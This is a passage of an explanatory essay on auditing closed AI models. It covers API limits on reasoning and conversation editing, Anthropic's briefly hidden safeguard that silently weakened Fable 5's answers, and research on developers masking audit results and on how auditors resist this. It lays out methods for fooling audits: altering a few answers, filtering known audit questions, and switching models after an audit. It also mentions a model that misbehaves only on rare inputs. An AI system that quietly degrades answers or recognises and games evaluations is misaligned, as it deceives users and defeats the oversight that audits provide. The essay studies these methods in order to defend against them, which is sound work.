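Another test compares a model's answers with reasoning switched on and off. If the loan chatbot shows a 0.8-point gap without reasoning and none with it, the reasoning is correcting a bias that remains in the quick answers. Anthropic no longer allows this comparison on its Fable models or Opus 5.5, which are its most capable. Auditors can still run it on some smaller models. Haiku 5.5 lets customers switch reasoning off except at the two highest effort levels, and Sonnet 5.5 has a similar setting that removes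 the reasoning before an answer.

The newest restriction limits the editing of earlier turns in a conversation. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can build on them. Before the restriction, an auditor could let Claude work through ten steps of a loan application, change only the borrower's name in the first message, and see whether the eleventh step changed.

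Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces a new rule that the instructions, tools and messages before each block of a model's reasoning must be the same ones that produced it. The API checks them and returns an error if they differ. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all API accounts. Customers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and the model then continues without that reasoning. They can still add to the end of a conversation, according to Anthropic's technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*.

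Anthropic acknowledges that editing has legitimate uses but says it is also a common method of distillation. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of hidden reasoning by changing what came before it. Distillers do this with thousands of fake accounts, and a model trained on the results can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks or weapons development.

The loan auditor now has two imperfect options. The first is to re-run the application from the start with a new name, but this would also change steps two to ten. The second is to drop the reasoning, but this would remove information as well as change the name. The auditor could make the comparison fair by also dropping the reasoning from the unedited version, but both versions would then be weaker than the system customers use.

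OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its hidden reasoning between turns and the API automatically shortened long histories. OpenAI changed both settings together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a Mozilla.ai post that promotes Mozilla.ai's own product, discusses the result and notes that OpenAI and Google also encrypt the reasoning that customers carry between turns.

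Interface changes also make audits harder to replicate. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic introduced this limit to protect private information in leaked transcripts and to stop distillers from moving their material to a new account after a ban. If an auditor gives a conversation to a second team to check, that team's request succeeds, but the API leaves out the reasoning.

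### What outside researchers lose

These changes affect some research more than others. Researchers can still run a name-swap audit, though at a higher cost, because it needs only prompts and replies. The changes do much more to limit studies of why a model gives an answer, or of what it does after its own mistake. They also make it harder to compare models over time. If researchers find a fault in Opus 4.5 by prefilling its answers, they can't repeat the test on Opus 4.6 to see whether Anthropic fixed it.

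Researchers can still use all of these features on models whose weights they can download and run themselves. But a finding about one model may not apply to another, and outsiders can't use it to hold a closed model's developer to account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can keep using the methods they deny to others, so each restriction widens the gap between what a developer can find out about its model and what outsiders can check.

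O'Reilly's article argues that developers could offer a more advanced API alongside the simple one, since several already run more than one. But if anyone could sign up for it, so could people trying to copy the model through distillation. Limiting access to researchers the developer has vetted is more promising. This would keep the tools away from fake accounts, but it would also let the developer choose its auditors.

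### The hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5

A customer whose prefill returns an error knows that the channel has closed. In June 2026 Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected partners, but more safeguards. In the launch announcement on 9 June, Anthropic listed three kinds of request that Fable 5 would pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while notifying the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

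The 319-page system card described a fourth kind of safeguard, which the announcement had left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the passage in full. If a request concerned developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, applying a steering vector or making small changes to the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

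Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the least scrupulous developers would ignore the ban. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's later explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed the company to release the model sooner with few false alarms.

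*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that automated jailbreaks probe a classifier by trying many versions of a prompt and building on the ones that get through. An attacker who is told when a request is blocked learns which versions failed, but one who gets a slightly worse answer learns very little. The essay also raises the objection that, if silence is so effective, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater.

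An auditor, like an attacker, needs to know when a safeguard has altered a model's answers. Suppose an outside evaluator wanted to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development. Most of the test's requests would set off the hidden safeguard, so a low score could mean either that the model was not very capable or that Anthropic had weakened its answers. The score might be accurate for Fable 5 as customers received it but wrong for the underlying model, which Anthropic's staff were using as Mythos 5.

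The uncertainty also affected people whose work Anthropic had not meant to restrict. Much research on AI safety involves training models, and the essay reports that its author's friends in the field could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Hidden errors are harder to correct because users can't report false alarms they don't know about. They also wouldn't notice if the safeguard gradually expanded to cover more topics.

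Criticism began within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had changed the policy. Goldman reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company, as well as open-source researchers who usually don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. An Anthropic spokesperson apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic would now visibly route requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8, and its API would give a reason for each refusal.

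On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the relevant section of its *System Card* (2026) to describe the visible safeguard, and recorded the replacement in a changelog. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 the next day after a US export-control directive and restored it on 1 July. Outsiders therefore had at most three days to measure the hidden safeguard's effect.

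The visible safeguards also complicated outside tests, but evaluators could account for them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Neither figure is the accuracy of Fable 5's weights on the whole test, but the gap shows how much the safeguards affect the score. If the safeguards had been hidden, Vals AI would have had one score and no way to separate out their effect. One reader of the essay later had a request switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch.

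Anthropic's spokesperson warned Goldman that with visible safeguards, users might see more false alarms while the company improved its classifiers. Lambert, who develops open models, still preferred the visible version in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, because users could now easily find out whether Fable 5 was restricting a given project. The concealment had damaged Lambert's trust more than a disclosed restriction would have. Lambert also wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profits access without the safeguards, since knowing about a restriction doesn't help a researcher whose work it blocks.

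The reversal applied to one safeguard on one model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a developer could use the same methods, even on a single group of users, to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject or to favour a particular company or government. Published standards for how a model should behave would offer little protection if the developer could override them while the model was running. The hidden safeguard arguably overrode Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which Claude should make clear when it is not helping fully.

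Forethought wants developers to pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind, and to apply their behaviour standards to the whole deployed system. Employees could then report violations. Forethought admits that a pledge is fairly weak protection and hopes that third parties will eventually verify compliance. Verifying it from outside will be difficult. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard on Fable 5 would have affected fewer than one organisation in a thousand, so most auditors could have tested the model from their own accounts without receiving a weakened answer.

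## Why a developer that knows the questions can pass without changing the model

A developer that recognises an auditor's questions can change the answers to those questions and give all other users the same answers as before. Computer scientists have studied this as a game between an auditor and a developer, mostly for models that answer only yes or no. In that simplified setting, they have proved how few answers the developer has to change and what the auditor would need to know to detect the changes.

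### The auditing game

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version of the problem. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. A regulator sends the lender an audit set of applications from two groups of people. The lender runs its real model on them and can change some of the answers before returning them. The regulator sees only the returned answers. Ordinary applicants still get the real model's decisions, so any such change is masking.

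The regulator scores the answers by the demographic parity gap, *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of group 1 and group 0 that the lender approves. The lender passes if the gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than a tolerance ε. For example, if the lender approves 60% of the men in the audit set and 48% of the women, the gap is 0.12, and the lender fails at a tolerance of 0.05. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes this as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on who gets approved and not on whether the decisions are right.

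By design, the game favours the developer, which receives all the questions at once and knows that they come from an auditor. A journalist who sends questions one at a time from an ordinary account is in a better position than this auditor. But regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and Meta's staff learned nearly as much as the developer in the game by working out which keywords people in Japan used to find scam ads.

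### How few answers need to change

Suppose that group 1 gets more approvals, with *n*₁ applicants in that group and *n*₀ in the other. If the lender changes one approval in group 1 to a rejection, *p*₁ falls by 1/*n*₁. If it changes one rejection in group 0 to an approval, *p*₀ rises by 1/*n*₀. Each change affects only one of the two shares, so it closes the gap by at most 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smaller group. To bring the gap down from *d* to ε, the lender therefore has to alter at least

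*m* = (|*d*| − ε) × *k*

answers, rounded up. It can normally get by with this minimum by making all its changes in the smaller group, as long as that group has enough answers of the right kind to change.

In Godinot and colleagues' example, the audit set has 400 questions, 200 for each group, and the gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. The developer has to alter 2 answers (0.01 × 200) to pass. The lender above, with a gap of 0.12 and a tolerance of 0.05, would have to alter 14 of 400.

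A longer audit doesn't make masking much harder. The developer must alter more answers, but they remain the same share of the total. When the groups are equal in size, that share is half the excess gap, or 3.5% for this lender. Unequal groups make masking easier. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to the smaller group, three altered answers would be enough.

Godinot and colleagues also applied the formula to models they had trained on public data, assuming that the developer wanted to hide half of the gap. The table gives some of their results.

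| Data | Groups compared by | Questions in audit set | Real gap | Answers to alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers | Gender | 6,750 | 0.028 | 38 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 1,389 | 0.164 | 39 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | Gender | 1,389 | 0.148 | 20 |
| Posts on Twitter (HateDay) | Language | 18,225 | 0.008 | 7 |

The second row is more worrying than the last. In the second row, the developer hides a difference of 8.2 percentage points between racial groups by altering fewer than 3% of its answers. In the last row, it alters only about one answer in 2,600, so it would almost never alter its answer to a canary (a question whose true answer the auditor already knows), but the gap it hides is only 0.4 percentage points.

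### When the developer's answers are the only evidence

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect that the answers were altered if they meet the pass mark. They measure fairness by the ratio of the two groups' approval rates and take their 80% pass mark from US employment guidelines, but the proof also works for other fairness measures.

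The developer knows the questions and how the auditor will score them, so it sends its model's real answers if they pass and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would. If no such set exists, every developer would fail, however fair its model, and the audit is useless. Otherwise, the developer sends the passing set and the auditor calculates a passing score. An honest developer with a fair model could have sent the same answers, so the auditor can't tell from the answers which kind of developer sent them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the developer can choose its answers to those in the same way.

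Garcia Bourrée and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It predicted this for women 0.24 times as often as for men. To push the ratio past 0.8, the simulated developer had to turn 32% of the women's negative answers into positive ones. An auditor with only one source of data would have concluded that the model was fair.

Their remedy is to compare the developer's answers with a second source that the developer does not tailor to the auditor, such as the public website that ordinary users see. In the simulation, the official audit interface stated each person's gender, but the public one gave only a first name, so the auditor had to guess gender from the name and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor accused the developer only if there were more mismatches than wrong guesses could explain. With 127 cross-checks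 out of 750 total queries, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time.

If the developer also recognises the auditor on the public website, it can defeat the check by giving the same altered answers there. The auditor also needs an independent estimate of how often the matching goes wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer that supplies this estimate can overstate it just enough to pass off its altered answers as matching errors.

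The single-source proof assumes the developer can alter any answers it likes. An auditor can do better if the alterations are limited. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives a method that still estimates the gap if each comparison between people in different groups has less than a one-half chance of being corrupted. A developer that picks 14 answers and alters them every time does not seem to meet that condition.

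### When the developer knows what the auditor expects

Auditors usually know something about what the answers should be. A regulator would suspect a lender whose model rejected people with high incomes and no debts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* calls this knowledge the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models the auditor would find plausible. In the auditor's two tests, the developer looks fair if its answers have no gap and honest if they could have come from a plausible model.

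The proof assumes that the developer's real model is plausible, so the auditor never accuses an honest developer of lying. It also assumes that at least one plausible model is fair, since otherwise the auditor would know the result before asking anything. A developer that knows the auditor's prior can therefore always pass both tests by finding a plausible, fair model and sending its answers. For example, if the regulator checks the lender against a public dataset of past loans and expects 80% of its decisions to match what happened, the lender can look for answers that treat the groups equally and are still 80% right.

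The paper therefore recommends that the auditor collect its own labelled data, meaning cases with known correct answers, and keep it private. The auditor counts how often the developer's answers disagree with the labels and accuses the developer of manipulation if the count is above a threshold. Because the developer cannot see the labels, it cannot aim for answers it knows will pass. Its best option is to make its answers fair while changing as few of them as possible.

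The auditor's chance of catching the developer depends on the auditor's labels. We can picture each possible set of answers as a point in space. The plausible ones form a ball around the labels, with a radius τ set by the threshold, and the fair ones form a flat surface. The developer's real answers lie in the ball, and the developer moves them to the nearest point on the surface. The auditor catches the developer if that point is outside the ball. Let δ be the distance from the labels to the surface. When δ is almost as large as τ, the surface barely cuts into the ball, so nearly every manipulated set of answers ends up outside. When δ is zero, the surface passes through the centre of the ball. Moving to the nearest point on the surface then never takes the answers further from the centre, so the auditor never catches the developer.

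Private labels are therefore most useful when the correct answers are unequal between groups, because any equal set of answers must then contain errors. But if the lender had really changed its model to approve both groups equally, its answers would contain errors too, and a strict auditor might mistake this honest repair for masking. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the developer's real model is always plausible, but in practice an auditor has to choose a threshold without that guarantee.

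In the paper's experiments, models predicted attributes such as whether a person was smiling from photographs of celebrities, and whether someone had a job from Minnesota census records. The simulated developer applied four standard methods for making a model fairer, but only to the auditor's questions. It could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, and most of the methods could hide the difference completely.

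The researchers then set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. As the number of cases grew, the unfairness the developer could hide fell to zero for smiling, but not for the other photo attribute they tested or for either employment model. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and extra ones stand out. Employment is harder to predict from a census record, so even the best model makes enough errors for the developer to hide altered answers among them. Loan repayment is probably closer in difficulty to employment than to smiling.

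### Switching models after the audit

A developer can also answer every question truthfully and change its model once the audit is over. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced this scenario. The auditor can repeat the same questions at any time, so the new model has to give the same answers on the audit set. It can answer differently everywhere else, so the auditor needs to know how far the fairness gap can then move.

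Suppose, adapting Yan and Zhang's example, that the lender rejects everyone in group 0, so the gap is the share of group 1 that it approves. Group 1 has 200 people. The regulator asks about 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds that the lender approves 50. The resulting gap of 0.5 is a good estimate on the day of the audit. Afterwards the lender can approve any number of the other 100 people, so the real gap could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If the regulator asks about the same 100 people again, it will get the same answers as before.

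The regulator can do much better if it knows what type of model the lender uses. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a certain credit score and nobody below it. The regulator can narrow the cut-off to a thousandth of the scale in ten questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. It then knows nearly all the other answers, and the lender can't move the cut-off far without changing an answer the regulator has seen. Something similar is true of linear models, whose decisions depend on a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Yan and Zhang note that under favourable conditions the number of questions grows with *d* × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the regulator will accept, while for random sampling it grows with 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is less than 7.

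Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that this advantage disappears when the developer's models can fit any data. The answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about the next. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the shares of groups 1 and 0 that the auditor has not asked about. Among the models that agree with the audit set, the one with the highest gap approves every unaudited applicant in group 1 and rejects every unaudited applicant in group 0. The one with the lowest gap does the reverse. The audited answers contribute equally to both gaps, so the gaps differ by *u*₁ + *u*₀.

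This sum depends on how many people the auditor asked about in each group, but not on which people. An auditor who picks the same number of people from each group at random therefore does as well as one who uses the best possible strategy. After asking about 10% of each group, either auditor can only narrow the future gap to a range 1.8 wide, when the widest possible range is 2. Narrowing it to 0.1 would require asking about 95% of everyone. An auditor who doesn't know what type of model the developer uses faces the same limits, because they must allow for any model.

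Godinot and colleagues extended the argument to models that can fit any audit set of up to a certain size and still be accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. They proved only a lower limit on how far the gap can move for these models, so the conclusion is weaker than for models that can fit anything.

Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, connects this result with the one about the auditor's prior. Both concern the minimum an auditor must know, beyond the model's answers, to get any guarantee. Knowing the type of model is enough when the model is simple, but not when it can fit any data.

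### Experiments on model capacity

Most models fall between a single cut-off and a model that can fit anything. Godinot and colleagues tested four types, from linear models to large collections of decision trees, with 500 settings in all. The data covered 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and the incomes of 22,268 adults. For each setting, they measured capacity, or how well the models could fit randomly assigned labels. They then calculated how far the gap could move after a random audit of 10% of the people.

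The gap could move further when the models had more capacity. On the student and income data, the range came close to its maximum of 2. The effect was smaller on the defendant data, where no setting could fit random labels well.

The most accurate settings usually did not have the most capacity. On the defendant and income data, they allowed almost no change in the gap, so a developer that chooses its best-performing model is fairly easy to audit. But a developer that wants to evade the audit can choose a setting with more capacity, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

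That figure probably understates what a developer gives up by evading the audit, because it compares the most accurate model under each setting, not the models that would produce an extreme gap. A lender that approved every man and rejected every woman the regulator had not asked about would make many bad loans and turn away many good customers. The range shows what a developer could do without being caught, which may be far more than it would want to do.

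Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the game restricts developers too much. An audit set that satisfies Yan and Zhang's condition determines almost the whole model, so a lender that has to keep its answers on that set can hardly update its model, even for good reasons such as a change in the market. They propose that the developer declare which kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then works out which of those would keep the gap the same. This suits an honest developer better, but the auditor has to rely on the declaration.

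### From yes/no answers to free text

The proofs about a single source and about the auditor's prior apply to chatbots with little change, because neither depends on the form of the answers. If a developer knows the questions, the marking scheme and what the marker would consider a natural reply, it can produce replies that score well and seem natural. Free text gives an honest auditor more evidence, since a clumsy patch may show up as a stock phrase or a sudden change of style, but a developer that knows the auditor looks for such signs can avoid them.

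The formula for the number of altered answers still applies if the auditor converts each reply to a number within fixed limits. Godinot and colleagues, who derived it, note that it can be adapted to other fairness measures and to questions with more than two possible answers, as long as altering one answer can only change the result by a known amount. They expect this to work for numerical answers too.

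The loan chatbot from the first section advised accepting 7.1% on average for white names and 7.9% for Black names, with 500 questions for each. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.1 points, the developer must close 0.7 points of this 0.8-point gap. If the chatbot always quotes a rate between 5% and 15%, one altered reply can move a group's average by at most 10/500 = 0.02 points, so the developer must alter at least 0.7/0.02 = 35 of the 1,000 replies. It would need to alter more than that because few of the real quotes are near the limits, and it would want a further margin for error because the chatbot's answers vary from run to run. The formula doesn't apply if the auditor judges each reply as a whole, without a fixed scale.

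Private labelled data is useful only for questions with a correct answer, such as the date of an election. Nobody can label the right interest rate or starting salary for a model to recommend, so name-swap tests like those Salinas and colleagues ran have no labels to compare the model's answers with. The calculation of how often the auditor catches the developer also applies only to yes/no answers.

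The result about random sampling applies to language models only by analogy, because its proof needs a finite list of possible inputs. Nobody can list every prompt, and an auditor will try only a negligible share of them. A developer also can't set a language model's answer to each prompt independently, because training the model on one question changes its answers to similar ones. This helps the auditor, but none of the capacity experiments involved a language model, so they don't show how much. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work.

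However, a chatbot's developer controls more than the model. The developer could store the old replies to the audit set, return them whenever those questions came up, and send everything else to a new model. The deployed system would always agree with the audit, whatever the new model did. This gives the developer much of the freedom that the proof assumes, without needing a model that can fit any data.

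Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related result that covers language models directly. It concerns a model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, which make up a small share *s* of the test questions but a larger share *t* of real use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model does *L* more harm on those inputs than on others. Now compare it with a safe model that behaves identically everywhere else. If an auditor draws *m* test questions at random, the chance that none of them reveals the difference is (1 − *s*)^*m*. The auditor then has to give the same estimate for both models and must be wrong about at least one. In the worst case, the average error in the estimated harm is at least

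(*tL*/4) × (1 − *s*)^*m*.

For example, if bad inputs make up one in 10,000 test questions but 20% of real use, and *L* is 1, an auditor who asks 1,000 questions will have an average error of at least 0.045. Asking many more questions would eventually lower this minimum. But if a filter recognises every audit question, the auditor never sees the bad behaviour, so *s* is zero and extra questions make no difference. Srivastava is writing about behaviour hidden in the model, but the same calculation applies when a developer alters the answers.

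The result is much weaker for an auditor who can choose each question in light of earlier answers. The error that Srivastava can then guarantee is below *sL*/4, or 0.000025 in this example, which is too small to matter. To get a stronger limit, Srivastava assumes that the bad inputs carry a cryptographic signal that the auditor can't recognise. A developer that already has the auditor's questions needs only a stored list to tell them apart from ordinary ones.

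## Keeping the test questions secret

A developer that knows an auditor's questions can pass by changing a few answers, so auditors try to keep the questions secret. A held-out probe is a test question that the auditor withholds from the developer until the audit, or never reveals. Never revealing a question is difficult with a closed model, because the auditor has to send it to the developer's computers to get an answer.

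### How secret questions leak

Suppose the loan auditor writes 500 new questions and shows them to nobody. A filter that looks for the old wording won't catch them, so the first run gives a fair result. But the questions are now in the developer's logs. If the auditor sent them all from one account in an afternoon, staff who later read about the audit could easily find them. Spreading the questions over several accounts and mixing them with ordinary requests makes them harder to find, if the company's terms allow it.

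A contract can require the developer to delete an auditor's prompts after a few days, or never to store them. This stops staff from studying the questions later. But an outsider can't check that the company deleted them, and a filter that recognises questions as they arrive doesn't need a stored copy.

The research group Epoch AI keeps most of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, secret. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". It also checked that the model did as well on public benchmarks there as it did on DeepSeek's own service. Epoch AI could use another company's servers only because DeepSeek publishes its weights. When Epoch AI tests a closed model through its developer's API, the developer receives every question.

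Questions also leak when an auditor publishes them so that others can repeat the test, and each reported score reveals a little about which answers the auditor counts as correct. How much a leak matters depends on the test. A developer that sees a FrontierMath problem still has to solve it. A name-swap test has no secret answers, so a developer with the 500 loan questions can calculate its model's gap and close it.

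### Fresh questions and rotation

An auditor can publish the rule that generates the questions, but not the questions themselves, and draw new ones for each audit. The loan auditor might specify that each question combines a name from a list, an income and debt within set ranges, and one of several hundred wordings. Critics can then judge whether the test is reasonable without seeing the questions, and a developer that wants to be sure of passing has to remove the gap across all the questions the rule can produce.

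Whether that is a repair depends on how much the rule covers. If it produces only typed English questions about car loans, a filter for such questions will pass every audit, and the customer who uploads a payslip will still be quoted 7.9%. A large number of possible questions doesn't help if they are all alike. The 42 templates and 40 names in Salinas and colleagues' study make 1,680 prompts, but a filter would need to recognise only the 42 templates.

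Rotation means retiring questions after one use, which makes each audit less precise. An auditor with 1,000 questions who plans ten audits can use only 100 in each, so the random error is about three times as large as with all 1,000. Results may also change between audits because the new questions are harder or easier. One remedy is to repeat some old questions alongside the new ones. If the gap has closed on the old questions but not on comparable new ones, the developer has probably patched the questions in its logs.

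### Fixing the questions in advance

Secrecy makes the auditor harder to check. A developer that fails a secret test may suspect that the auditor chose the questions after seeing the answers. The auditor can rule this out by publishing a hash of the questions before the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. When the auditor later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions are the originals.

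The auditor should add a long random string, called a salt, to each question before hashing it. Otherwise a developer could hash every question it thought likely and look for matches. A computer could do this for 1,680 name-swap prompts almost instantly.

Some auditors never want to release the whole test. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way for them to reveal a sample that outsiders can trust. The owner of the test hashes every item with its own salt and registers the signed list of hashes with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which produces a new one every three seconds, then determines which items the owner has to reveal. The owner can't predict the number when registering the list, so it can't steer the sample away from bad items. The owner fails the check if it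 doesn't produce a selected item.

A sample of this kind usually catches widespread faults but often misses rare ones. If the owner has to reveal 10% of the items, the sample will include at least one bad item more than 99% of the time when there are fifty, but only 10% of the time when there is one. The owner could also register several versions of the list and show only the one with the most favorable sample. With ten bad items among 1,000, a single sample misses them all 35% of the time, but at least one of five samples does so 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues prevent these repeated attempts by having both sides agree on a name for the list in advance. An honest server refuses to register a second list under the same name.

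A hash shows that the questions haven't changed, not that they are good or that the developer hasn't seen them. An auditor who had given the developer a copy could still publish a valid hash.

Under one scheme, the developer publishes a similar cryptographic commitment to its model, so that it can't pass the audit with one model and serve customers another. But in the procedure that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes, the developer receives the audit data before it commits, so it could fit a model to the questions and then commit to that model. The auditor should therefore obtain the commitment before releasing any questions.

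### Why reuse wears out a test

A developer can learn the answers to a test from its scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how this can happen in machine-learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where contestants see the questions but not the correct answers. Take a test with *n* yes/no questions. A contestant submits *k* lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 questions and 400 random lists, the score would be about 57%, although the contestant would score 50% on new questions.

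Reusing test questions can mislead people who are not trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy could only be 50%, because the analyst had used that set both to choose the attributes and to score them. A developer that uses an auditor's scores to choose between versions of its model makes the same mistake.

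Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which lets people reuse a held-out set safely. In an audit, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor gives the developer a practice set and keeps a held-out set. For each version of the model, the auditor calculates the average score on both.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points with a little random noise added, the auditor reports the practice score, which the developer already knows.
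3. If they differ by more, the auditor reports the held-out score with some noise added, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget *B*.
4. When the budget runs out, the auditor retires the held-out set.

The developer therefore learns about the held-out set mainly when its model has overfitted, meaning that it does much better on the practice set than on new questions. Suppose the auditor wants all *m* answers to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is possible if the number of held-out questions is of the order of

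(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is the usual one for *m* tests planned in advance, and the second accounts for the developer's ability to react to each result. Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the auditor can answer a huge number of queries as long as few of them draw on the budget.

The formula leaves out a very large constant. For 100 queries, a budget of ten, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof would require about 55 million held-out questions. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those settings for practical use. In their experiment, much looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 examples, but without a guarantee.

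Their second method, SparseValidate, gives a usable guarantee if the auditor reveals less. The auditor answers only yes or no when asked whether the held-out score is close to the practice score, and stops after a fixed number of noes. With 100 queries and at most two noes, there are only about 5,000 possible sequences of answers, so the developer can't learn much. By a standard bound, about 2,400 questions are enough to keep any one held-out score within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. A test used only once would need about 740.

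Blum and Hardt's Ladder suits an auditor who wants to publish a developer's best score so far. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, its error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for an ordinary leaderboard under the attack described above. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%. Halving the Ladder's bound takes about eight times as many questions. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can achieve an error below the order of (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/2).

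In a simulation of the attack, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest. A contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor would therefore have to count all of a developer's models and test accounts together.

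Thresholdout and the Ladder stop leaks through scores but not through logs. Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the developer never sees the held-out questions, so the auditor would have to run the model on its own computers. The Ladder allows the developer to see the questions but requires a secret answer key. Neither method helps with a name-swap test of a closed model, because the developer receives the questions and there is no answer key.

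### The oblivious audit

In the 2026 paper that supplied the formula for the minimum number of altered answers, Godinot and colleagues propose a different approach. The developer sees all the questions but never learns which ones count. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set of questions.
2. The developer answers all of them, puts the answers in a table and sends the auditor a fingerprint of the table. It can't change an answer later without the auditor noticing.
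3. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the candidates, adds some canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks whether the developer has altered any of the canaries' answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's table without revealing which entry. Suppose a row of the developer's table contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number and sends the list to the developer. The developer, who can calculate with the encrypted numbers but not read them, multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, one retrieval took about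 a millisecond from the smallest table and under four seconds from the largest, which held 8 gigabytes.
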